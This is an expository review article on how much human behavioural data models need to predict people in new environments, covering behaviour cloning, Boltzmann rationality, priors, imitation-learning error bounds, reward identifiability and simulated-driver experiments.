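# How much human data a model needs to predict human behaviour in a new environment

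## What a human model predicts, and how its need for data is measured

A human model is a program that outputs the probability of each action a person might take in a given situation. Given a chess position, it might assign 40% to one move and 25% to another; given a survey question, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Economists and psychologists have built such models for decades, mostly to test theories of how people decide. Developers of AI systems want them for more practical reasons, but records of human behaviour are slow and expensive to collect, and developers often need predictions for a setting in which nobody has recorded any. How many records a model needs depends partly on its prior, which is the set of assumptions about behaviour it has before it is fitted to those records. A model that starts with the assumption that people pursue goals has less to learn than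 one that starts with no assumptions, provided that people in the new setting do pursue goals.

### What developers use human models for

A program that learns by trial and error to work with people needs more practice than people are willing to provide, so developers let it practise with a human model. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) describes how to do this for a cooking game with two cooks. Developers train a human model on recorded games, have it play one cook, and train an AI cook to score as highly as possible with it. This training rewards the AI cook for exploiting the human model's mistakes, which leads to situations that two people would rarely reach and where the model has little data behind its predictions.

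The same problem occurs with chatbots. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the results. When the simulated user was a language model told to act as a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure rose to 58% when the same language model was first fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset) on messages that real users had typed. On a benchmark of real user requests, using a larger model as the simulated user improved results only when that model was fine-tuned. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that language models acting as users cooperate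 too readily and seldom show frustration, so AI agents succeed more often with them than with people. This may partly explain why the role-playing models were less useful for training.

Human models also help to infer what people want from what they do. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, made an assistant that helps a player build a house in the block-building game Minecraft without knowing which house the player has in mind. Such an assistant uses Bayesian inference. If an action is likely for a player who wants a flat roof and unlikely for one who wants a gable, the assistant should raise its probability for the flat roof when it sees that action. Those likelihoods come from a human model, and a bad model leads to the wrong house even when the evidence is good. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, too many to check one by one, so Laidlaw and colleagues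 trained a neural network to predict the player's actions and which blocks belong where. Real players needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses with the assistant's help.

Another use is simulation, in which the model replaces people entirely. Social scientists would like to try out a questionnaire or an experiment on simulated respondents before they pay real ones. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a language model built for this purpose by fine-tuning on questionnaires, personal writing and the results of published experiments.

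### Environments, policies and rewards

An environment consists of the situations a person can be in, the actions available and what each action leads to. Researchers usually formalise it as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken there. *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) surveys the methods that build on this formalism. It also includes a reward function, a numerical description of what a person or program is trying to achieve. For a commuter, the reward might be minus one for every minute on the road. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one episode, such as one drive to work. A human model is a policy built to approximate the person's own.

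The most direct way to obtain that copy is behaviour cloning, which trains a model by supervised learning to reproduce recorded human actions. The model is usually a black box, such as a neural network with no built-in account of why people act, and it has little basis for predicting actions in situations unlike the recorded ones. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour and then predicts what someone with that reward function would do. A commuter who dislikes traffic in one city probably dislikes it in another, so the inferred reward function can carry over to the new city even though the individual turns do not.

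In self-play, a program trains by playing with copies of itself and uses no human data. It learns to play well, but not necessarily like a human. In the cooking game of Yang and colleagues, people spend about 55% of time steps waiting because the game's clock runs fast, while the self-play program never waits.

Inferring rewards, or predicting from them, requires some assumption about how closely people follow their rewards. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

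P(option i) = exp(β × value of i) / [sum over all options j of exp(β × value of j)]

The number β is the rationality coefficient. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the formula with a commuter who has three routes to work, A, B and C, worth 4, 5 and 1. With β = 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 148.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 205.7, gives probabilities of 27% for A, 72% for B and 1% for C. If β is 0, values make no difference and each route gets a third. If β is 2, B rises to 88% and A falls to 12%. Only differences between values matter, so adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. For longer tasks, the formula applies to whole trajectories, and each trajectory's value is its total reward.

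The formula is attractive because it needs no record of this commuter's behaviour, only the values of the routes and one number for β. But its prediction doesn't adjust to what the commuter does. If the commuter takes route A four days running, the formula still gives B a 72% probability on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan's own model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, is meant to correct this.

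### What counts as a new environment

Researchers who report that a model predicts people "in new environments" may mean any of three things. The first is new instances of a familiar task. Yang and colleagues' kitchens, for example, differ in where the walls, pots and ingredients are, which allows some 10^13 layouts, but the goal is always to deliver soup. The second is a new kind of task with different actions and goals, as when a model trained on choices between gambles has to predict how people negotiate. The third is new people, who face a task covered by the training data but differ in skill or taste from those who supplied it. All three are distribution shifts, in which the model is used in situations that differ from those in its training data, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the others.

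Ye and colleagues tested two of them. Chiron receives some of a person's answers and predicts the rest. For people outside the training data, it predicted a mean of 52.2% of answers correctly in 25 domains that the training had covered. In four domains left out of its training in prediction, the figure was 39.1%. This gap is only a rough measure of how much harder a new domain is, because the two sets of questions differ. Language models without Chiron's training also did worse on the four domains, where the best of them scored 37.0%, compared with 42.5% on the 25 covered domains. Chiron's lead over the best competitor, which is more informative, therefore shrinks from about ten percentage points to two. The four domains were not wholly new to Chiron, since three of the four questionnaires also appear in the data for a separate part of its task, the scoring of personality traits.

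### Counting the data

Studies report the size of their datasets in decisions, people, environments or hours, and the choice of unit can make the same dataset look large or small. Yang and colleagues recorded one game of 400 time steps in each of 40 kitchens. Two cooks acted at every step, so the dataset contains 32,000 decisions, more than half of them decisions to wait. It covers 40 environments but, in effect, only one person, since both cooks were copies of a single simulated human. A second game in every kitchen would double the number of decisions without adding new kitchens or people.

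Large totals need the same scrutiny. Ye and colleagues count 1,411,750 decisions and 288,307 person records, across 36 domains and 78 experiments. They constructed 307,904 of those decisions for virtual respondents, to fit experiments that had published only averages and spreads. Hours are the natural unit for driving and other continuous activities, because the number of "decisions" recorded from a given drive grows in proportion to how often the equipment takes a reading.

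The most important unit of data depends on what will be new when the model is used. A model that will predict the behaviour of unfamiliar people needs training data from many people, and one that will predict behaviour in unfamiliar kitchens needs data from many kitchens. Recording more decisions from the same few people or kitchens is a poor substitute.

### Learning curves and measures of error

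A learning curve plots prediction error against the amount of training data. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, estimate one by dividing a dataset into blocks of a given size, training on each block in turn, testing on the rest of the data, and averaging the errors. They repeat this with larger blocks to trace the curve. The curve typically falls fast at first and then flattens. When the test data come from a different environment from the training data, the curve may flatten at a higher error, and more data from the old environment then help very little.

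Two measures of error recur in this literature. Mean squared error suits predictions of a quantity, such as the share of people who pick an option. It is the average squared difference between prediction and observation, so an error of 20 percentage points counts four times as much as an error of 10. Cross-entropy suits predictions of single actions. Each action's score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it, and cross-entropy is the average score. In the route example, the score is 0.33 for a commuter who takes B, 1.33 for one who takes A, and 4.33 for one who takes the improbable route C.

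Suppose commuters actually take A 60% of the time, B 35% and C 5%. The Boltzmann prediction then has an average cross-entropy of 1.127. Even a model with exactly the right percentages would score 0.824, because commuters vary. The remaining 0.303 is the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions, which measures how far apart they are and is zero when they are equal. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of each option's true probability divided by its predicted probability. A guess of one third for each route scores 1.099, so for these commuters Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 predicts slightly worse than making no assumption about their goals.

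Average cross-entropy can hide a failure. Yang and colleagues compared cloned models that started from random settings with ones that started from a self-play program, and found almost identical cross-entropy. Yet the models that started from random settings never delivered a soup. They put too much probability on waiting, the most common action, which has little effect on the average but leads to mistakes in the few decisions the task depends on.

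### The noise ceiling

A model that knows only the three routes cannot improve on the 0.824 in the route example. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach, given that people vary and are inconsistent, and an error figure is hard to interpret without it. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) scores a theory by dividing its improvement over a naive guess by the largest improvement possible. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard psychological account of choice under risk, predicts the amounts of money at which people value lotteries with a mean squared error of 67.38. It is still 95% complete, because almost all of the remaining error is variation that no model could predict from the lottery alone. The paper's best model of how people try to produce random sequences is only 24% complete.

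To find the largest possible improvement, Fudenberg and colleagues predict what a person will do from what other people did in exactly the same situation. This requires many answers per situation, which a new environment lacks. Another method is to split the participants in half and measure how closely the two halves' average answers match. In *auto-psych* (2026), in which AI agents proposed psychological theories and tested them on people, this method gave a ceiling of 0.80 for the share of variance explained. The best model reached 83% of that ceiling, or about 66% of the total variance.

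The ceiling also depends on the model's inputs. A model given a person's earlier choices can predict more accurately than the best possible model of the average person, because some of the variation that looks like noise across people is stable within each person.

Small samples add another kind of noise. If 7 of 10 people choose an option, the observed 70% may be far from the true rate, and a model that predicted the true rate perfectly would still show an error. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* gives the correction for mean squared error, which is the observed share times one minus that share, divided by the number of people minus one. The correction is 0.023 for 7 out of 10 and 0.002 for 70 out of 100. Unlike the error from people's inconsistency, this error shrinks as more people answer.

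### What a prior is worth

In simple models, a prior is equivalent to an exact number of observations. For example, a Beta(a, b) distribution is a standard prior for the rate at which people choose an option, such as the safer of two gambles. It acts like *a* earlier choices of the option and *b* choices against it. After *n* real observations, *x* of them in favour, the average estimate is (a + x) / (a + b + n). Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) explain in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* that this is a weighted average of prior and data, with weight a + b on the prior and *n* on the data. A Beta(8,2) prior therefore has a mean of 80% and counts as ten observations. The flat prior Beta(1,1), which treats all rates as equally likely, counts as two.

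If the true rate is 30%, *x* averages 0.3n, and the estimate under Beta(8,2) falls to 40% when (8 + 0.3n) / (10 + n) = 0.4, which takes 40 observations. Under the flat prior, it takes two. If the true rate is 80%, Beta(8,2) has the advantage instead.

| Observations | True rate 30%: Beta(8,2) | True rate 30%: flat | True rate 80%: Beta(8,2) | True rate 80%: flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
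| 2 | 72% | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| 10 | 55% | 33% | 80% | 75% |
| 40 | 40% | 31% | 80% | 79% |
| 100 | 35% | 30% | 80% | 79% |

These averages over many samples leave out the scatter of any single small sample, which mean squared error includes. When the true rate is 80%, ten observations with the Beta(8,2) prior give the same error as about 38 with the flat prior, a saving of 28. When the true rate is 30%, 40 observations with the Beta(8,2) prior give the same error as about 12 with the flat prior, a loss of 28. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, describe such a prior as subtracting information from the data. In their illustration, an analyst with 100 observations and a conflicting prior does no better than one with 70 observations and a neutral prior. Enough data eventually overcome the error. With 1,000 observations, the mistaken Beta(8,2) prior cancels the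 benefit of about 90, or 9% of the total, compared with 70% with 40 observations.

A neural network also has a prior, but not one given by explicit parameters like *a* and *b*. Yang and colleagues point out that a network with random initial settings in effect assumes that people act almost at random, while one that starts from a self-play program in effect assumes that they act almost optimally. Researchers have to use learning curves to measure how much such assumptions are worth. Gao and colleagues measure the error of a language model that has seen no data from the task, then find how much of that data an ordinary statistical method needs to do as well. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of respondents to a large American household survey. Its prior knowledge was worth at least 590 observations for predicting who owned a home, but for predicting who smoked, they could not rule out that a single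 observation was enough to match it.

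## Theory: what behaviour in one environment can and cannot reveal about another

A learning curve shows how much data a model needed in a setting that has already been tested. For untested settings, researchers have tried to prove what any method could learn from a given kind of data, even an unlimited amount. Their theorems concern idealised people and programs, but they help to identify which errors shrink with more data.

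### How small errors grow over an episode

A model can predict recorded decisions well and still produce unrealistic episodes. The recordings contain only situations that people reached. When the model controls a simulated person, its own actions determine which situations come next, and one unusual action can lead to a situation missing from the recordings, where further errors are likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a bound on the resulting penalty that grows with the square of the episode's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the bound for a model trained to imitate a person. If the model errs in a fraction e of the situations the person encounters, and the penalty for a single step is at most 1, then its total penalty over T steps exceeds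 the person's by at most e × T², and in some tasks the difference is that large.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, T, using a model that never recovers from a mistake. Its first mistake comes at step t with probability e × (1 − e)^(t − 1), and it then gets that step and every later one wrong, T − t + 1 steps in total. Suppose a commute has 100 junctions and the model errs at one junction in 1,000. It would make 0.1 wrong turns on average if each mistake were isolated, but 4.9 if it went wrong at every junction after its first mistake. Doubling the commute to 200 junctions raises the second average almost fourfold, to 18.8.

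How much compounding errors matter depends on how the model is used. An assistant that interprets a player's latest action only needs a prediction for one step, from a situation the player has reached, so the model's errors don't compound. When an AI cook trains with a human model for whole games, the errors can build up over the entire game.

The growth is slower where mistakes are easy to repair. If one wrong action adds at most u to the long-run cost, and the model errs at rate e in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most u × T × e. DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, lowers the error rate in those situations by letting the cloned policy act, asking the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, adding the answers to the training data and retraining. This takes more of the expert's time. It also requires people to say what they would do in situations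 they did not get into themselves, and their answers may differ from what they would really do.

### When the length of the episode stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that error need not grow with the square of the episode's length. The paper analyses cloning that minimises cross-entropy, the usual practice. A trajectory's log-probability is the sum of its actions' log-probabilities, so this training fits entire trajectories. The proof considers the share of episodes in which the model and the person would differ at least once. Both pass through the same situations until they differ, so the share is the same whichever of them is in control, and recordings of the person are enough to estimate it.

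For a person who always acts the same way in the same situation, the model's expected shortfall in total reward after n recorded episodes is at most

8 × R × ln(2N / δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the range of the total reward in an episode and N is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates, R = 1 and δ = 5%, about 1,400 episodes guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, error did not grow with the length of the episode, though the experts in those tests were trained programs and not people.

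The guarantee holds only if R does not grow with T and the model uses the same parameters at every step. If a person can earn up to 1 at each step, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. People also vary in what they do, which slows learning. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes instead of twice as many. If rewards also accrue at every step, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy can again grow with T².

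Another condition is that the true policy is among the candidates, but no realistic set of models contains a person's exact policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the best candidate lies at a small squared distance from the truth, standard training can return a model at roughly T times that squared distance. Any method that adds up losses step by step has the same problem. An estimator that avoids it exists, but is impractical to compute. More episodes do not remove this error, because it comes from the set of candidates.

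With continuous actions, such as steering angles, error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in systems that dampen disturbances by themselves. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* for models that output a smooth, deterministic action. Plain cloning avoids this exponential growth if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. A thousand near-identical drives could therefore be less useful than a smaller number of varied ones.

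A developer may also want to know what people would do if they made no mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose action is random noise with probability η at each step. To recover the error-free policy from recordings, a learner may need a number of episodes proportional to (1 − η)^−(T + 2), where T is the number of steps in an episode. For a 5% error rate, that factor is about 190 over 100 steps and 32,000 over 200 steps. If the learner can act and ask the same noisy expert what to do in the situations it reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially with T. A model meant to predict people's mistakes as well as their good decisions does not face this problem.

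### Situations that the recordings do not contain

The guarantees so far hold only when developers use the model in the environment that supplied the recordings. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies the case where the expert's policy stays the same but its actions have different effects, as when a car trained on dry roads drives on ice. If the expert encounters only situations that never occurred in the old environment, even infinite recordings can't determine what the expert would do in them, because policies that match the recordings perfectly can differ in any way in the new situations.

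Goel and colleagues therefore let the model abstain. Their algorithm selects a few policies that all fit the recordings and stops as soon as one of them would act differently from the policy in use. Selecting them requires data on the situations the expert encounters in the new environment, but not on the expert's actions there. Dashcam footage without a record of the steering would be enough. For deterministic policies, the rate of unnecessary stops in the old environment and the extra loss before stopping in the new one both shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recordings. More recordings help the model recognise where it cannot predict, but they don't show what people do there.

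### Separating what people want from how they plan

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour in the old environment and can use it to predict behaviour in unseen situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour does not determine the reward function without an assumption about how the person plans.

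They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer can see only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. Three explanations, which they call degenerate, fit every possible policy:

- The person is fully rational and receives a reward of 1 for whatever action they in fact take and 0 for any other.
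- The person is fully anti-rational, always choosing the worst action, and receives −1 for the action they take and 0 for any other.
- The person has no goal. The reward is always 0, and the planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.

Each of the more plausible explanations also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged. In the Boltzmann formula, for example, routes worth 4, 5 and 1 with β = 1 have the same probabilities as routes worth −4, −5 and −1 with β = −1, since only the product of β and value enters the formula.

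Suppose a commuter can get to work in 20 minutes by motorway or 35 minutes by a coast road. The commuter takes the motorway every day. Then roadworks lengthen the motorway journey to 50 minutes.

| Explanation | Usual route | Predicted route during roadworks | Better route for the commuter during roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants a short journey | Motorway | Coast road | Coast road |
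| Anti-rational, wants a long journey | Motorway | Coast road | Motorway |
| Rational, values taking the motorway in itself | Motorway | Motorway | Motorway |
| Anti-rational, dislikes taking the motorway | Motorway | Motorway | Coast road |
| No goal, takes the motorway by reflex | Motorway | Motorway | Either |

All five explanations fit the daily record, and another thousand ordinary days would not distinguish between them. One day of roadworks would show whether the commuter cares about time in some way or just sticks to the motorway. But a rational commuter who wants a short journey and an anti-rational one who wants a long journey would choose the same route in every environment, so their choices can't tell us which is which, even though a helpful assistant should treat them in opposite ways.

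Armstrong and Mindermann mainly study this last kind of ambiguity. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so nothing remains to predict, and show that this knowledge still does not determine the person's reward function. An assistant that maximises one compatible reward function could therefore incur at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not choose among the explanations

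When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each explanation consists of a planner and a reward function that together generate the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The programs for the three degenerate explanations are only a few lines longer than that, so these explanations are about as simple as any can be.

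A plausible explanation is probably longer, because it must say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes only what people pay, while an explanation must also include how much of each price reflects a liking for the product and how much reflects the irrelevant number. This part of their argument is a conjecture. The mirror image, however, is known to be almost as short as the explanation it reverses, because it adds only two minus signs.

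Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out degenerate explanations. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves them close to the minimum complexity. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, does not exclude them either, because each explanation has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two parts to be similarly complex would exclude the three standard cases but allow mixtures of them. The argument depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the plausible explanation is a single symbol, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that no reasonable language would be like that.

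Simplicity can still help with prediction. In the cooking game, a list of what to do in each of 10^13 kitchens would be far longer than a program that plans how to deliver soup. If the shortest program for people's behaviour across all these kitchens contains such a planner, then even the "no goal" explanation contains it and makes the same predictions as the explanation that the cooks want to deliver soup. Simplicity therefore helps predict what the cooks will do without settling whether they want to deliver soup.

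### Replies to the argument

People infer one another's wishes every day and often agree, so the problem seems solvable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as rational and which goals are likely. For example, assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational excludes the mirror images. The result is therefore a reason to state the assumptions openly rather than to give up on inferring rewards. They see promise in methods that start with Boltzmann rationality and adjust the planner to fit a person's systematic errors.

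Another reply is that many apparent errors are the best use of limited thinking time, at least in the environments where human minds evolved. If so, researchers could specify a planner without listing biases separately. Armstrong and Mindermann object that nobody knows how to work this out in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

An observer could also look inside the decision-maker. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. If Alice were a program, an observer could find out which explanation is right by reading her code. If she is human, the observer would first have to know what the relevant activity in her brain represents, which is itself a hard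 problem.

The argument is less of a problem for a developer who only wants predictions, because explanations that predict the same action everywhere are equally useful. Recordings from changed environments can also rule out some of the explanations whose predictions differ. But with recordings from only one environment, the developer needs an assumption to decide whether a commuter would choose whichever route saves time or stick to the motorway.

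### An agent with known goals can still be unpredictable

Suppose an observer knows what an agent wants and knows that it plans perfectly. Its actions in a new environment may still be uncertain, because they depend on what it believes about cause and effect. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived exact limits for this case. Their subject is AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that satisfies four assumptions:

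- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, meaning a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and from unobserved factors.
- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- It is "grounded": in the familiar environment, its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision.
- The observer has data on every decision, the circumstances and the resulting utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1.

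Their main theorem concerns a known change that fixes some variable Z at the value z. The observer can rule out a decision d\* exactly when some other decision d would be better under every causal model that fits the observations. If the agent learns nothing further before it decides, the condition is

E_d[Y | z] × P_d(z) − (E_d\*[Y | z] × P_d\*(z) + 1 − P_d\*(z)) > 0

where P_d and E_d are the probabilities and averages observed under decision d. The first term is the lowest expected utility that d could have after the change. It uses the cases in which Z already had the value z and assumes a utility of 0 in all the others. The bracket is the highest expected utility that d\* could have, and assumes a utility of 1 in the other cases. When no alternative d satisfies the condition, the observations fit both a model that favours d\* and a model that does not.

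Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure is coded 0 or 1, and 40% of patients have a 1. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI will now treat patients who also take a drug that sets blood pressure to 1. The observations don't settle which treatment is better for the new patients, because 60% of the original patients had blood pressure 0, and no observation shows what the AI expects for such people once the drug has changed it. Treatment 1 might work for between 40% and 100% of the new patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%, so treatment 1 could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better. One causal model that fits all the observations gives success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, while another gives 40% for treatment 1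 and 80% for treatment 0.

These are exact probabilities, so data on a million more patients from the same population would not narrow the range. The range would narrow if more of the original patients resembled the new ones. If the success rates stayed the same, the agent would be certain to choose treatment 1 once more than two thirds of the original patients had a blood pressure of 1. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range. If the observer and the agent know only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, the observer cannot rule anything out.

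People satisfy the assumptions only roughly. They hold false beliefs about familiar environments, and they do not reliably maximise expected utility. Researchers rarely observe people's utility directly, and a commuter may never try a route that looks bad, so the data would not show its effects. Bellot and colleagues relax several assumptions, which widens the bounds. If the agent's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the observer sees only a proxy for utility, and the agent agrees with at least 90% of the successes the proxy records, the limit falls to −0.64. If the agent ignores small differences in utility, the observer can rule out a decision only by finding an alternative that is better by a clear margin.

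Knowing what people believe can reduce the number of causal models that fit their behaviour. For example, most drivers expect roadworks to cause delays, and a human model that includes this expectation can exclude many causal models that the recorded journeys alone would allow.

### Observing the same person in several environments

Even when the planner is known, behaviour in one environment may not determine the reward function. Suppose a commuter follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The motorway leads to the north car park and the coast road to the south one, and the commuter takes the motorway on 73% of days. Under the formula, the motorway and north car park together must be worth 1 more than the coast road and south car park. The commuter may prefer the motorway by 1 and not care where to park, or prefer the north car park by 1 and not care about the road. Any other combination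 of preferences that adds up to 1 fits equally well, and more days of data would not distinguish between them.

If new exits swap the car parks, the commuter's choices distinguish these possibilities. A commuter who cares only about the road still takes the motorway on 73% of days, while one who cares only about parking now takes it on 27%. The two environments provide two equations for two unknowns, the commuter's preference between the roads and preference between the car parks. Solving them predicts behaviour in a third environment. For example, if both roads led to the north car park, the commuter who cares only about the road would take the motorway on 73% of days and the other commuter on 50%.

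*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the general problem. Observing experts whose actions have different consequences, or who discount the future differently, can in certain cases determine the reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect choices. The reward function cannot be fully identified, however many experts are observed, if the environment contains variables that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. For example, a liking for sunshine doesn't influence which of two routes someone takes if both are equally sunny. The inferred reward function may still be good enough to find the best policy in a new environment, and the paper gives conditions for when it is.

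Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a researcher who can give actions any consequences needs only a logarithmic number of environments to recover as much of the reward function as behaviour can ever determine. Repeated halving illustrates how so few can suffice. Suppose a sea view is worth between 0 and 64 extra minutes to a driver who always chooses the better option. If the driver accepts a coast road that takes 32 minutes longer, the view is worth at least 32 minutes, and the next test can use a delay of 48. Six such choices locate the value to within one minute. A thousand choices with the delay fixed at 32 minutes would show only whether the view is worth more or less than that. Researchers can seldom redesign an environment so freely, but Amin and Singh also show that choosing greedily from a fixed set of environments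 is close to optimal.

These methods assume that the driver's reward function stays the same across environments and that the researcher knows how the driver plans. These assumptions about people reduce the amount of data needed, but the mirror-image problem returns without them.

### What more data can replace

Once a model has learned from many recordings from one environment, more of them will not remove the error that remains in a new environment. To reduce that error, a developer needs recordings from other environments or an assumption about people, for example that they pursue stable goals and understand their surroundings. Recordings from the first environment cannot test this assumption if rival assumptions predict the same actions there.

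The theorems mostly describe worst cases, in which the unseen situations are as misleading as the mathematics allows. Real kitchens have much in common with each other, as do real roads, so the remaining error may be small. Researchers have to measure it, either with simulated drivers whose true behaviour is known or with forecast intervals for transfer error, which is a model's error on data from a setting other than the one it was trained on.

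## Experiments with simulated humans, where the true behaviour is known

To find out how a human model fails in new situations, researchers need to know what people would have done there, but they can seldom collect enough behaviour to tell. Some therefore replace the people with a program whose rules they wrote. From those rules, they can compute the noise ceiling and the correct prediction for any situation, including those missing from the training data. They can also generate as many recordings as a learning curve needs, and change one rule at a time to measure how much worse a model performs when it is still based on the old one.

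Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction) to ask when a robot should assume that people pursue goals. An answer based on real people would soon be out of date, because psychologists keep improving their theories, and getting it would mean letting robots fail around people many times. The answer would also depend on how much data a developer can collect. The paper therefore asks which kind of model serves the robot better, given a certain quantity of data and assumptions that are wrong by a certain amount.

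### Overtaking a simulated driver

In the experiment, a robot car starts behind a car driven by a simulated human. The human plans five time steps ahead and weighs keeping away from the other car, staying in the middle of the lane, moving forward, avoiding harsh acceleration or steering, and staying on the road. Choudhury and colleagues tuned the weights until the driving looked natural. They also let the human see the robot's plan and choose the best response to it, which they admit is a strong assumption.

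The robot has similar goals but gives ten times as much weight to moving forward. It does best by moving slightly out of the centre of the lane, so that the human makes room. Braking or fully changing lanes earns less. To find the best manoeuvre, the robot has to predict how the human will react to its movements.

The theory-of-mind learner assumes that the driver is pursuing a goal and predicts actions by planning for that goal. It starts with the correct list of five concerns and the correct planning method, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights from recordings of the human driving near a car that follows various paths. The black-box learner fits a neural network with more than 30,000 parameters to the same recordings. In a second version of the black-box learner, the robot repeatedly drives with the current model, records how the human responds, and retrains the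 model, much as in DAgger. A model-free learner makes no predictions about the human and improves the robot's driving by trial and error alone.

The score was the robot's average reward from 25 starting positions. The theory-of-mind learner needed the least data and earned the highest reward. Its robot drove almost straight ahead while the human moved aside. The interactive black-box learner nearly matched its reward, but needed about 100 times as much data, and its robot had to swerve further. The ordinary black-box learner never learned to overtake. Its robot made moves that the cars in the recordings had not made, and the human responded in ways that were not in the recordings either. The theory-of-mind learner could predict those responses by planning from the human's point of view.

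The model-free learner needed several orders of magnitude more data than the others and still did worse. Practising on an empty road first hardly helped, because the robot was no better at dealing with the human once one appeared.

These results come from conditions that most favour built-in structure, since the theory-of-mind learner was given everything about the driver except five numbers. They also come from a single task, and Choudhury and colleagues expect other tasks to need different amounts of data. The two black-box learners used the same kind of network, so the gap between them suggests that such models depend on the kind of interaction they learn from as well as the amount of data.

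### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

Choudhury and colleagues then altered the driver in seven ways without adjusting the theory-of-mind learner to match. They compared this learner with the interactive black-box learner because the ordinary black-box learner had already failed.

| Altered driver | What changed | Which learner earned the robot more |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in the blind spots | Theory of mind |
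| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in the blind spots | Theory of mind |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the robot angles towards the lane | Theory of mind |
| Bounded controls | Can accelerate and turn only half as sharply | Theory of mind, though both earned less |
| Uneven distance | Minds cars in front or behind differently from cars alongside | Theory of mind up to about 900 samples, then black box |
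| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Theory of mind up to about 500 samples, then black box |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops dead when a car comes close behind | Black box, by a wide margin |

The first three rows are weaker evidence for theory of mind than they look. The learner was wrong about the driver, but its mistakes rarely mattered in this task. A robot that overtakes from behind is almost never in the human's blind spot, and the lane-prediction rule had no effect because both cars started in the same lane. In a task with cars side by side, the same mistakes might lower performance considerably.

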